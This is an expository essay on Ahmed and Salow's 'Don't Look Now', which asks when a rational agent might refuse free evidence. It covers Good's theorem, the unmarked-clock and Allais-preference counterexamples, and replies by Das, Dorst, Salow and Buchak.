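# Ahmed and Salow's "Don't Look Now": when it can be rational to refuse free evidence

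## Good's theorem and the weaker principle that Ahmed and Salow defend

Good's theorem, named after the British statistician I. J. Good, is a result in decision theory about the value of information. According to the theorem, an agent who maximises expected utility and revises her beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before she chooses. A free observation takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunity, and has no causal effect on what the available acts would achieve. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue that the practical advice to look before you leap, if looking is free, may be false, though it sounds too obvious to need a proof. They accept that Good's proof is valid but doubt that its premises hold of every rational agent. They count a case as a counterexample to the theorem if a rational agent would decline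 to look because one of those premises fails.

Ahmed and Salow give two such cases. In one, an agent glances at an unmarked clock and can't tell exactly where the hand points. The other involves the Allais preferences, a common pair of preferences between gambles that expected utility theory forbids. Neither case involves Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of the agent's own choice. The paper also doesn't argue for or against evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT), which disagree about that problem. EDT values an act by how good the outcomes it gives evidence for are, while CDT values an act by how good the outcomes the agent can expect it to cause are. Newcomb-like cases do raise a problem for the theorem, but other authors discovered it, and it concerns a different assumption.

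### The theorem and its proof

An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, a number between 0 and 1. Write Cr(h) for her credence in h. Good worked in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, where an act is simply an assignment of payoffs to the ways the world might be: a bet on heads pays $1 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 if it doesn't. The expected utility of an act a is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the agent's credence that she will get it:

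EU(a) = Σₕ Cr(h) · a(h)

Here a(h) is what act a pays if h is true. Dollars stand in for utility, which simplifies the sums and changes nothing else. An agent who must choose now from a menu of acts takes one with the highest expected utility, so the value to her of choosing now is maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) · a(h).

Now suppose that she can look first. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "it will rain tomorrow" and "it won't", and Good assumes that the observation is sure to teach her exactly which member of some partition is true. On learning p she updates by conditionalization: she replaces her credence in each h with her earlier credence in h given p, that is, Cr(h & p) divided by Cr(p). Then she takes whichever act looks best in the light of her new credences. Beforehand she doesn't know which p she will learn, so the value of looking first is an average over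 the possible answers. Good's theorem is the inequality between the two values:

Σₚ Cr(p) · maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h | p) · a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) · a(h)

The proof has three steps. First, Cr(p) times Cr(h | p) is Cr(h & p), so the left-hand side equals Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h & p) · a(h). Second, exactly one member of the partition is true, so Cr(h) is the sum of Cr(h & p) over all the p, and the right-hand side equals maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h & p) · a(h). The two sides now differ only in that the agent picks a best act for each answer on the left and a single act for all the answers on the right. Third, let a* be the act she would choose now. For each p, the act that is best given p scores at least as well on that p as a* does, because a* was among the candidates. Summing these comparisons over every p gives the inequality.

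Ahmed and Salow explain the reasoning with an analogy from taxation. A government wants to maximise the nation's total net income and must pick one tax regime from a list. Suppose it could instead choose the best regime on the list for each State. Net income in every State would be at least as high as under any uniform regime, and since everyone lives in exactly one State, the national total would be too. The States correspond to the possible answers, and their populations to the agent's credences.

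### A bet on Red Rum

Ahmed and Salow use a horse race as their illustration. You can bet on Red Rum, winning $1 if he wins and losing $1 if he doesn't, or you can decline. Before deciding, you may listen for free to a tipster who will forecast either a win or a loss. Ahmed and Salow leave the probabilities open, but suppose you think the two forecasts are equally likely, and you give Red Rum a 0.8 chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 0.3 chance if the tipster forecasts a loss. Your current credence in a win is then the average, 0.55, so a bet placed now has an expected value of $0.55 − $0.45, or $0.10. That is better than declining, so you would bet without the tip. If you listened to the tipster, you would bet only if the forecast was a win.

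| What happens | Probability | Bet without listening | Listen, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "win", Red Rum wins | 0.40 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Forecast "win", Red Rum loses | 0.10 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Forecast "lose", Red Rum wins | 0.15 | +$1 | $0 |
| Forecast "lose", Red Rum loses | 0.35 | −$1 | $0 |
| Expected value | | $0.10 | $0.30 |

Listening is worth $0.30, three times as much as betting blind. The whole difference comes from the two rows in which the tipster forecasts a loss, where the tip saves you a dollar with probability 0.35 and costs you a dollar with probability 0.15.

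A tipster who was reliably wrong, so that the 0.8 and the 0.3 changed places, would be just as valuable to you, because you would bet after "lose" and decline after "win". But if Red Rum had a 0.6 chance of winning even after a forecast of a loss, you would bet whatever you heard, and listening would be worth $0.40, the same as not listening. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that, in general, looking is strictly better whenever there is some chance that the result will change the decision, and otherwise makes no difference.

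The third row of the table shows that the gain is only in expectation. With probability 0.15, you listen, decline the bet, and the horse wins. Your evidence was true (the tipster did forecast a loss), but it misled you. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a purer example, in which you learn a truth about the very thing your decision depends on. You think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, an average of 7. So you would stay in. Then you learn, truly, that it isn't rainy. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go, and it turns out to be windy. You get 6 units, when you would have stayed in and got 8 if you hadn't learned anything.

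Asking whether it was rainy was still the right policy. Two times in three the answer is no and you go out for an expected 10; one time in three it is yes and you stay in for 8. That averages about 9.3, against 8 for not asking. The theorem guarantees only this sort of average, calculated with the credences you have before you look. It doesn't imply that true information always improves a choice. The two claims are easy to confuse, which is probably much of why "look before you leap" sounds like a platitude.

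### Where the theorem came from and what it takes for granted

The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why, if a probability is always relative to some body of evidence, we should prefer the one that rests on more. Good answered him in 1967 with a proof in a three-page note. Torsell (2024) recounts the earlier history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a similar argument in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left a proof in a two-page note that he never published. The statistician David Blackwell took the subject much further in 1951, and Savage proved a version in 1954. Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with the theorem itself. Torsell is more cautious, because Hosiasson's argument deals with a special problem of repeated bets and Good's is general, though the core mathematics is the same.

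Skyrms also lists the proof's unstated assumptions. One is that performing the experiment must not affect what it is meant to test. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is sure that it's dry because he lit it earlier to check. The agent must also be certain beforehand that she will conditionalize on the result and then choose the act that is best by her new credences. Suppose a prisoner expects her captor to insert a worm into her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes. She has good reason not to observe anything. So does a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then picks the worst act available.

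London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add a social condition, which they trace to the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Other people may respond to an agent acquiring information in a way that leaves her worse off than if she had stayed ignorant.

These exceptions do little to undermine the proverb. Lighting the match isn't free, and neither is an observation that prompts one's rivals to act; the prisoner and the compulsive loser know that they will misuse what they learn. The theorem also doesn't require observation to make any proposition certain. Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, extends it to experiences that only shift an agent's credences. The agent must regard the coming shift as genuine learning, meaning that her current credence in any proposition, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be, say, 0.7, is also 0.7.

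Ahmed and Salow challenge two assumptions that are harder to dismiss. The first is that an observation always teaches exactly one member of a partition. The second is that rational preference follows expected utility, and in particular obeys Independence, the axiom that a preference between two acts does not depend on their outcomes in events where both have the same outcome. An agent could depart from either assumption without being careless, compulsive or affected by a brain worm.

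### Conditionality

Even if those assumptions are doubtful, Ahmed and Salow think a weaker form of the proverb survives without them. Their principle, which they call Conditionality, is that you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely.

Suppose that you are about to bet on a coin, which may be biased, and that your menu has two items, a bet on heads (H) and a bet on tails (T). To make your bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow is to choose from a longer menu instead:

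- HH: bet on heads if it rains, and on heads if it doesn't.
- HT: bet on heads if it rains, and on tails if it doesn't.
- TH: bet on tails if it rains, and on heads if it doesn't.
- TT: bet on tails if it rains, and on tails if it doesn't.

HH is a bet on heads and TT a bet on tails, whatever the weather, and including these two options makes the principle safe. If you think that rain has nothing to do with the coin, HT is no better than a plain bet. But having HT as an option does no harm, because you can always take HH or TT and get exactly what H or T would have given you.

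None of this requires you to find out whether it rains. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that places your bet for you and can detect what the coin is made of, which you can't. You program it to bet one way if the coin is made of one material and the other way if it is made of another, and you may never learn which it was. Conditionality recommends using the computer, but Good's theorem doesn't apply, because you observe nothing before the computer bets.

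The restriction to questions, which Ahmed and Salow treat as partitions of possible answers, also comes from the nature of conditional plans, not from anything about learning. A conditional plan makes sense only if its conditions don't overlap and together cover every case. Suppose someone resolves to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. They can't carry out the plan if the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which meets both conditions, and the plan doesn't cover a Citroën 2CV, which meets neither.

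The proof is even simpler than Good's. Let M be the original menu and M* the menu of plans that depend on the answer to the question. For any act a in M, the plan "do a, whatever the answer" belongs to M* and is worth the same as a in every possible situation. So M* contains an equivalent of every act in M. The best item in a finite collection is at least as good as the best item in any part of it, so the best plan in M* is at least as good as the best act in M.

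This works for any way of scoring acts, not just expected utility. The only substantial assumption, which Ahmed and Salow call Representability, is that some value function gives one act a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. This amounts to requiring that she never prefers each of two acts to the other, and that if she likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then she likes a at least as much as c.

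That is much less than expected utility theory demands. Most theories that give up Independence still meet it, although Ahmed and Salow mention one exception, disappointment theory. Some theories that allow vague credences also fail it, because they allow acts that an agent can't rank against each other. But many defenders of these vague-credence theories hold that an act that is unacceptable on a short menu stays unacceptable on a longer one, which also implies Conditionality.

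Conditionality is hard to deny, but it favours the longer menu without supplying any means of getting it. For most people most of the time, the only means is to find out the answer and then decide. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye proposes a replacement for Good's theorem that stays closer to evidence-gathering: more evidence is preferable to less, provided that the agent is certain to follow whichever of the plans it makes available looks best in advance. Ye argues that this principle is more powerful than Conditionality, and it does compare sources of evidence that Conditionality doesn't obviously rank. The proof above shows that a finer question gives a longer menu, but a forecast that is right nine times in ten isn't a finer version of one that is right seven times in ten. Still, Ye's principle relies heavily on its proviso, since an agent who is certain to stick to the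 plan that now looks best has already escaped one of the two ways in which, on Ahmed and Salow's account, free evidence goes wrong.

### From Conditionality back to Good's theorem

Deriving the proverb from Conditionality requires two further premises, Questions and Equivalence. According to Questions, every observation completely answers some question that one could specify beforehand. According to Equivalence, a rational agent who learns an answer and then chooses gets the same outcome as if they had chosen beforehand among plans that depend on the answer.

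Good's theorem follows from these principles. By Questions, any free observation completely answers some question. By Conditionality, the agent does at least as well choosing among plans that depend on the answer as she does choosing from her original menu. By Equivalence, looking and then choosing amounts to choosing among those plans. So she does at least as well by looking first.

The Red Rum bet satisfies both premises. The tip completely answers the question "which forecast will the tipster make?" Equivalence holds too. Suppose you never hear the tip but can instruct a clerk who does. Of the four possible plans, always betting is worth $0.10, betting only after "win" is worth $0.30, betting only after "lose" is worth −$0.20, and never betting is worth nothing. You would tell the clerk to bet only after "win", which is what you would do yourself if you listened.

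This agreement follows if an agent maximises expected utility and conditionalizes. The expected utility of a plan is a sum with one term for each possible answer, so she can find the best plan by finding the best act for each answer separately. When she later learns that p is true, conditionalization divides every figure in the term for p by Cr(p), which leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged. Ties aside, she then picks the act that her earlier self would have written into the plan. The argument depends on treating the terms separately, which Independence justifies. Ahmed and Salow report, without printing the proof, that Equivalence follows from Independence together with Representability and a weak assumption about how preferences change over time.

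The derivation is valid, so anyone who accepts Conditionality and believes that some rational agent would refuse free evidence has to give up Questions or Equivalence. Ahmed and Salow hold that each of their two cases defeats a different one. A glance at the unmarked clock doesn't completely answer any question that one could have asked in advance, so Questions fails. An agent with the Allais preferences can get a complete answer and understand it, but may still choose differently afterwards from how she would have planned, so Equivalence fails for her.

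## The unmarked clock: evidence that you cannot identify

Ahmed and Salow take their clock from Timothy Williamson, who devised it for a different purpose. It has a blank face and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 evenly spaced directions, which we can number 0 to 59. You get one quick look. If the hand is at 52, you can reliably judge that it is somewhere from 51 to 53, but you would be unreliable about anything more exact. The same goes for every other position. Ahmed and Salow suggest that your evidence is the strongest claim you can reliably get right. So if the hand is at 52, your evidence is that it is at 51, 52 or 53, and if it is at 53, your evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

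These two pieces of evidence overlap, since both are true when the hand is at 52 or 53. Members of a partition can't overlap, so the 60 things you might learn from a glance don't form one.

Because of this overlap, you can receive a piece of evidence without knowing which piece it is. Suppose the hand is at 52 and you know how the clock and your eyesight work. You learn that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53. If you also knew that this was what you had learned, you could work out that the hand was at exactly 52, because no other position gives you that evidence. But you can't read the clock that precisely. For all you know, the hand is at 53 and your evidence is "52, 53 or 54".

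### Two losing bets

Before you look, you think all 60 positions are equally likely. You can buy either of two bets, or neither. Each costs 60 cents. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even number, including 0. Each bet is worth 50 cents to you, 10 cents less than it costs, so if you choose now you decline both.

Suppose you look first, and the hand is at 52. Your evidence leaves 51, 52 and 53, each with credence 1/3. Two of the three are odd, so ODD is now worth about 67 cents to you. You buy it for 60 cents and lose your money, because 52 is even. If the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves two even numbers and one odd one, so you buy EVEN and lose again. Each number's neighbours have the opposite parity, so the same thing happens wherever the hand is. You know before you look that looking will lose you 60 cents, so you should refuse.

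You are an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with precise credences. You conditionalize on exactly what you learn, and you know beforehand that you will. But the assumption that the observation is partitional fails, and so does Questions.

It can still seem puzzling that you buy ODD, since you know that you receive the evidence "51, 52 or 53" only if the hand is at 52, in which case ODD loses. But you can't use that knowledge, because you don't know that you have received that evidence.

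Conditionality still holds in this case. Looking makes your bet depend on where the hand is, but in the opposite way to the one you would choose. If a machine could read the clock and bet on your instructions, you would tell it to buy ODD at odd positions and EVEN at even ones, and you would make 40 cents every time. Even telling it never to bet would do better than looking.

### Objections to the case

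The obvious reply is that you can always tell what your evidence is, so the description of the clock must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow find this natural, but they also find their own description of the glance natural, and the two conflict. They don't try to settle the matter, because they claim that Good's theorem isn't a platitude, and it isn't one if it holds only on a contentious view of inexact perception. That is a fair defence of the claim, but it leaves open whether the theorem is false.

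Another objection is that even if you can have evidence you can't identify, you couldn't act on it. You wouldn't know your credences after the glance, so you couldn't choose the bet that maximises expected utility given those credences. Ahmed and Salow think this relies on a mistaken picture, in which a rational agent surveys her credences and utilities, calculates the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. On their view, rationality constrains which choices go with which beliefs and desires, however the agent arrives at those choices. Their example is Chrysippus' dog, which is tracking its quarry and comes to three paths. It smells that the quarry took neither the first nor the second, and sets off down the third. The dog acts rationally given what it believes, though it doesn't know that it has beliefs.

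The dog example only partly answers the worry. Someone who knew how the clock worked might notice that she was about to buy ODD, infer that the hand was at an even number, and stop. Ahmed and Salow therefore offer a variant in which you get a slightly longer look whenever the hand is at an odd number. The extra time is enough for you to detect the hand's exact position but too short for you to notice. If the hand is at an odd number, you become certain that it is. If it is at an even number, you can only narrow it down to the usual three positions, and your credence in odd is 2/3. You buy ODD either way, so you can't infer anything about the hand from your preference for ODD. Half the time you win 40 cents and half the time you lose 60, an average loss of 10 cents. The loss is no longer certain, but you should still refuse to look.

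The remaining objection is that a glance may concentrate your credence on the middle position rather than spread it evenly over all three. If the hand is at 52 and you end up with credence 0.8 in 52 and 0.1 in each neighbour, you will buy EVEN and win. Ahmed and Salow accept that looking is a good idea then. But if your credence in each neighbour is y, your credence in the wrong parity is 2y, and you will buy the losing bet at any price between 50 cents and 2y dollars. There is such a price whenever y is above 0.25. With credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for instance, you will buy the losing bet at 55 cents.

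Ahmed and Salow see no reason why credence must be more sharply peaked than that. Your past guesses of the position at a glance might have been right one time in three and never off by more than one. They also sketch a mechanism by which credence would fall gently near the true position and drop abruptly to zero further out. Receptors in the eye fire fastest for the true position and more slowly for positions further away, along a bell curve, and a glance rules out a position only if its receptors fire below some threshold.

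### How far evidence can depart from a partition

Not every departure from a partition makes looking harmful. The economist John Geanakoplos gave weaker sufficient conditions in 1989, which Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, sets out and extends. Looking is safe, whatever your credences and whatever the bets, if the possible pieces of evidence meet three conditions:

- Your evidence is always true.
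- It is positively introspectible: whenever it entails something, it also entails that it does.
- It is nested: any two possible pieces of evidence either have no overlap, or one of them entails the other.

Suppose a wall is either red, or white but lit by a red light. If it is red, you see that it is. If it is white, you learn nothing, and you can't tell that you have learned nothing. The evidence isn't partitional, because what you learn when the wall is white leaves open that it is red. But it meets all three conditions. Looking does no harm, because if the wall is white you choose as you would have chosen without looking, and if it is red you know the truth.

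The clock meets only the first condition. Positive introspection fails because when the hand is at 52, your evidence rules out 54 but leaves open that the hand is at 53, where your evidence would not have ruled out 54. Nesting also fails, since "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" overlap but neither entails the other.

Replying to Ahmed and Salow, Das agrees that Conditionality is the kernel of truth in Good's theorem. But he objects that their only non-partitional case violates positive introspection, and does so because of a principle about margins for error that many philosophers reject. One could therefore dismiss the case by rejecting the principle. His objection is right about the main case but not about the variant with the longer look. In the variant, your evidence is the exact position at odd positions and the usual three positions at even ones, which satisfies positive introspection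 and violates only nesting. The variant still needs a margin for error at the even positions, though, so a critic of margins can reject it too.

Das's example needs no such margin. You are about to look at a wall and smell it. You are 99 per cent confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You know that at most one of these tricks is present. Suppose your senses give you only true evidence, and a failure of one doesn't affect the other. If the wall is red sandalwood, you learn that it is. If it is white, you learn only that it is sandalwood, and if it is ordinary wood, you learn only that it is red. Your credence in red sandalwood therefore rises in every case, to 1 in the first and to about 0.995 in the other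 two.

Das calls such an inquiry biased, and proves that for any biased inquiry there is a choice that you should make before looking. The choice is between a bet that pays 1 if the favoured proposition is true and a sure payment halfway between your present credence in it and the lowest credence you might have afterwards. Here the sure payment is 0.9925. You now prefer it to the bet, which is worth 0.99, but you are certain to prefer the bet after looking. By your present credence, looking therefore costs you 0.0025 in expectation. That is much less than the clock's 60 cents, but Good's theorem rules out any loss.

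Das concludes that three attractive claims conflict: that free evidence is always worth having, that evidence can include facts about the external world, and that rational agents conditionalize. Each way of resolving the conflict has drawbacks. One could replace conditionalization with the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield's rule, which has you update on the proposition that you received the evidence you did. In the clock case, this would prevent the loss, but only by making you certain that the hand was at exactly 52, as if you had perfect eyesight. Das points out that in the sandalwood wall case, it would have you drop your credence in red sandalwood to zero after smelling sandalwood. *Updating for Externalists* nevertheless recommends giving up conditionalization if evidence can concern the external world. It proposes another rule, meant to have the greatest expected accuracy among the rules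 that an agent with such evidence could really follow.

### Whether evidence could be like this

Dorst, in *Evidence*, draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of sure loss. Dorst wants to allow that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports, as long as they can still treat it as a guide. The proposed test is a principle called Trust. In its simplest form, it requires that on the supposition that the evidence warrants a credence of at least t in some proposition, your own credence in the proposition should be at least t:

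P(p | P(p) ≥ t) ≥ t

P stands for whatever credences the evidence warrants. Dorst also applies the test to evidence that you don't yet have, where the inner P stands for the credences that evidence will warrant. The clock fails this test badly, because your present credence in "odd" should be 0 on the supposition that a glance will warrant a credence of at least 2/3 in it. Only even positions have that effect. Dorst argues that evidence can't be systematically wrong in this way, and that a theory permitting it, as natural versions of Williamson's clock do, must be mistaken.

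Dorst agrees with Ahmed and Salow about the arithmetic of the bets but draws a different conclusion from it. They conclude that you shouldn't look at the clock, while he concludes that a glance couldn't give you evidence of the kind the example assumes. But part of Dorst's case for Trust is that free evidence ought always to be worth using, and someone who doubts Good's theorem because of the clock won't accept that premise.

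Dorst proved that Trust is necessary for evidence always to be valuable, and sufficient in a wide class of models. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, report a counterexample, found with the help of a computer, to the conjecture that Trust is sufficient in general. They replace Trust with a stronger principle, Total Trust, which holds exactly when evidence is always valuable. The original result still holds for models like the clock, where all your uncertainty about what to believe comes from uncertainty about what you have learned.

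Dorst's view also requires nesting, at least in those models, so it rules out the sandalwood wall as Das describes it. To fix this, Dorst divides the case in which both appearances are genuine into several, according to which fact you grasp more firmly. Seeing the colour would then leave some of these cases open, and smelling the wood would leave others open. Das finds this arbitrary, because seeing that a wall is red gives you no information that could exclude any case in which it is both red and made of sandalwood.

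Although "Don't Look Now" uses the clock example, Salow argues against it in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, which defends the principle that your evidence always tells you what is and isn't part of it. Salow argues that if the principle were false, you could rig an inquiry to favour whatever you wanted to believe. Suppose you would like evidence that your colleagues like you, whether or not they do. You ask a friend who knows the truth to set the hand to 53 if your colleagues like you, and otherwise to toss a coin and set it to 52 or 54. If they like you, looking at the clock tells you that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, which you knew already. If they don't, and the hand is at 52, you can rule out 54, one of the two positions the hand could have been in if they didn't like you. If you began with a credence of 1/2 that they like you, it rises to 2/3. The same thing happens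 if the hand is at 54. So looking can give you evidence that you are popular but can't give you evidence that you aren't.

Salow thinks it obvious that nobody could reassure themselves like this, and concludes that Williamson's description of the clock is wrong. The friend's instructions matter to the example. If all 60 positions were equally likely, your average credence in any proposition after a glance would equal your credence now, so the glance wouldn't be biased. Salow's argument is against the account of what you learn from a glance, and if that account is wrong for the friend's clock, it is hard to see why it would be right for the original.

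Salow suggests instead, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that what you learn depends on your best guess about the hand. You can identify this guess, but it may be off by one. Suppose it is equally likely to be one too low, correct or one too high. If you guess 52, you give 51, 52 and 53 a credence of 1/3 each, as before. But now, when you guess an even number, the hand is at an odd one two times in three. You buy ODD and make nearly 7 cents on average, so you gain by looking, as Good's theorem implies. The record of guesses that Ahmed and Salow imagine, right one time in three and never off by more than one, fits this account as well as it fits theirs.

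Salow's argument is compatible with *Don't Look Now*, which claims only that Good's theorem may be false. Salow's principle is also stronger than the theorem needs, because it excludes the plain red wall, where looking is harmless, as well as the clock. Salow admits that the conclusion is radical and that some readers will prefer to accept biased inquiry. In a footnote, Salow suggests a weaker view, that the principle may have exceptions as long as rational agents are always sure that their own case isn't one of them.

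### Two ways to value a glance

Whether the clock is a counterexample depends on how you measure the value of looking. You can average either the payoffs of the bets you would make after looking or the expected utilities you would then assign to those bets. A clock with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, shows the difference. A glance rules out the position opposite the hand and leaves the other three equally likely. The bets are the same as before.

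| Hand at | Positions left open | You buy | What you then expect | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 1 | ODD | about +7¢ | −60¢ |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | EVEN | about +7¢ | −60¢ |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | ODD | about +7¢ | −60¢ |
| 3 | 2, 3, 0 | EVEN | about +7¢ | −60¢ |

If you don't look, you decline both bets and get nothing. Looking is about 7 cents better if you judge it by the payoff you will expect after looking, but 60 cents worse if you judge it by the payoff you will actually get.

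Good's formula averages the later expectations, which for a partitional observation gives the same result as averaging the payoffs. With overlapping evidence the formula can't be applied as it stands, because it weights each possible piece of evidence by the probability that it is true. Here that probability is 3/4 for each of the four pieces, so the weights add up to 3 instead of 1. Using the probability that you will receive each piece, which is 1/4, fixes this and gives the 7 cents. But Ahmed and Salow deny that the formula represents the expected utility of looking when the evidence isn't partitional. They count payoffs, as do Das and Dorst.

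The two measures also agree if you now defer to your later credences, the condition that extends Good's theorem to experiences that only shift credences. As Dorst and colleagues note, Simon Huttegger and others have proposed a condition of this kind as the criterion for all genuine learning. On that proposal, a glance at the clock isn't learning, so it can't be a counterexample to a theorem about learning. Ahmed and Salow call such definitions objectionably narrow. Dorst and colleagues also find the condition too demanding, since an agent can surely learn something without being certain afterwards what her credences ought to be.

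For someone deciding whether to look, payoffs seem a better measure than later expectations. A pill that made you feel certain you would win every bet would give you very high expectations later, but you would have good reason not to take it.

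## The Allais preferences: agents who are averse to risk

The agent in Ahmed and Salow's second case differs from Good's agent in her attitude to risk, and blurred perception plays no part. If she asked her question, which is a clear one, she would get a true and complete answer and update on it correctly. Yet she expects to do better by not asking.

Suppose that someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random. Call it h1 if the number is 1, h2 if it is from 2 to 11, and h3 if it is 12 or more. Four gambles pay the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

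| Event | Probability | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| h3 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer a1 to a2, since a 10 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But most prefer a4 to a3, because a4 makes them millionaires for certain, while a3 carries a small risk of leaving them with nothing. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this pattern in 1953.

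Each preference seems sensible, but together they violate Independence. If h3 holds, a1 and a2 pay the same as each other, and so do a3 and a4. If h3 doesn't hold, a1 pays the same as a3, and a2 the same as a4. The two choices therefore differ only in what the agent gets under h3, where it makes no difference which gamble she picked. Independence requires her to prefer a1 to a2 if and only if she prefers a3 to a4. Expected utility theory requires the same, however much she values the larger prize, because the difference in expected utility between a1 and a2 always equals the difference between a3 and a4.

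### Why she would rather not know

Now suppose that before choosing she can find out, for free, whether h3 holds. If it does, she no longer cares which gamble she has. If it doesn't, a1 is now the same gamble as a3, and a2 the same as a4, so she must rank the two pairs in the same way. Because she ranked them in opposite ways before, in one of the two choices she will be at least open to taking the gamble that she now rejects. If she comes to favour the chance of $5 million, she will abandon a4 for a3. If she comes to favour the sure million, she will abandon a1 for a2. In that choice, from her present point of view, the information can only move her from the better gamble to the worse one.

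To see the size of the effect, one needs a theory that permits these preferences. The one that philosophers discuss most in this connection is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Buchak defends in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* against two critics. Order the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its value is then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) · [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

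The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. Each improvement is weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter, so the worst outcomes matter more than they do in expected utility.

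Suppose, for illustration, that $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her, and that r(p) = p². She has a 0.99 chance of getting at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of the further improvement to $5 million, so the value of a3 is 0.99² + 0.10².

| Gamble | Value before looking | Value if she learns that h3 is false |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.02 | about 1.65 |
| a2 | 0.0121 | 1 |
| a3 | 0.9901 | about 1.65 |
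| a4 | 1 | 1 |

She has the Allais preferences before she looks. If she learns that h3 is false, a3's chance of paying $5 million rises to 10/11, and she prefers a3. If she learns that h3 is true, a3 and a4 both pay $1 million. So in the choice between a3 and a4, looking and then choosing gives her the payoffs of a3, which she now values at 0.9901. Not looking gives her a4, which she values at 1, so she declines to look. In the choice between a1 and a2, she would take a1 either way, so looking does no harm.

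Questions holds here, since the observation tells her exactly whether h3 is true, but Equivalence fails. If she could make her gamble depend on h3 however she liked, she would plan to take a4 whether or not h3 is true, but she departs from that plan once she learns that h3 is false.

Ahmed and Salow's tax analogy helps explain why. Suppose the government also cares about equality, and that everyone in classes h1 and h2 lives in Alabama while everyone in h3 lives in Wyoming. Picking the best regime for each State separately ignores inequality between the States, so the result may be worse, by the government's own standards, than a single regime for both. An agent who dislikes variation across the possible outcomes of a gamble is in the same position. The certainty that made a4 attractive is a feature of the whole gamble, and she ignores it when she considers only the part where h3 is false.

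The difficulty extends beyond Allais's numbers. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, credit Peter Wakker with proving in 1988 that no decision theory can allow violations of this kind and still guarantee that free evidence is worth having, provided that agents make later choices according to the preferences they have at that time.

### The argument from exploitation

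Defenders of Independence often argue that anyone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose a bookie who knows our agent's preferences offers her a choice between a3 and a4. She can learn for free whether h3 holds and then choose, or she can pay $1 to choose without learning this. She foresees that learning this would lead her to choose a3, so she pays the dollar and takes a4, a gamble she could have had for nothing. If that makes her irrational, the fact that Good's theorem doesn't apply to her is no objection to the theorem.

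One reply, that there are no such bookies and that anyone who met one would walk away, seems weak. The bookie only illustrates the agent's willingness to pay for ignorance, which would be just as real if she had to buy earplugs to avoid hearing the evidence.

A better reply is that she never had the option of a4 for free. She knew that if she took the free information she would then choose a3, unless h3 held and the choice made no difference. Some philosophers go further and hold that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at each time, not over her life as a whole. Two prisoners who betray each other may both be rational, although they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Similarly, the agent before looking and the agent after looking may each choose rationally, although together they waste a dollar.

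Buchak's exchange with Briggs, one of her critics, tests these replies. In Briggs's version, the information comes with a small bonus. Using the figures above, suppose the bonus is worth 0.005 whatever happens. Looking and then taking a3 is now worth 0.9951, which is still less than 1, so the agent refuses both the information and the bonus. But looking and then taking a4 would have given her a4 and the bonus, which is better than a4 alone in every event. Briggs argues that this option was available to her because she could have taken each step in it, even if she could never have chosen all the steps at once.

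Buchak answers that this notion of availability doesn't fit the agent's method of choice, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. The agent predicts what she will prefer later, treats that later choice as fixed, and picks her best option now. This makes sense if she can influence her later self only as she might influence another person, by changing the incentives or removing options. On that view, nobody can ever choose the whole sequence. If instead a person is a single agent who acts over time, she should pick the best plan at the start and carry it out, which is called resolute choice. A resolute agent would look, collect the bonus and take a4 regardless.

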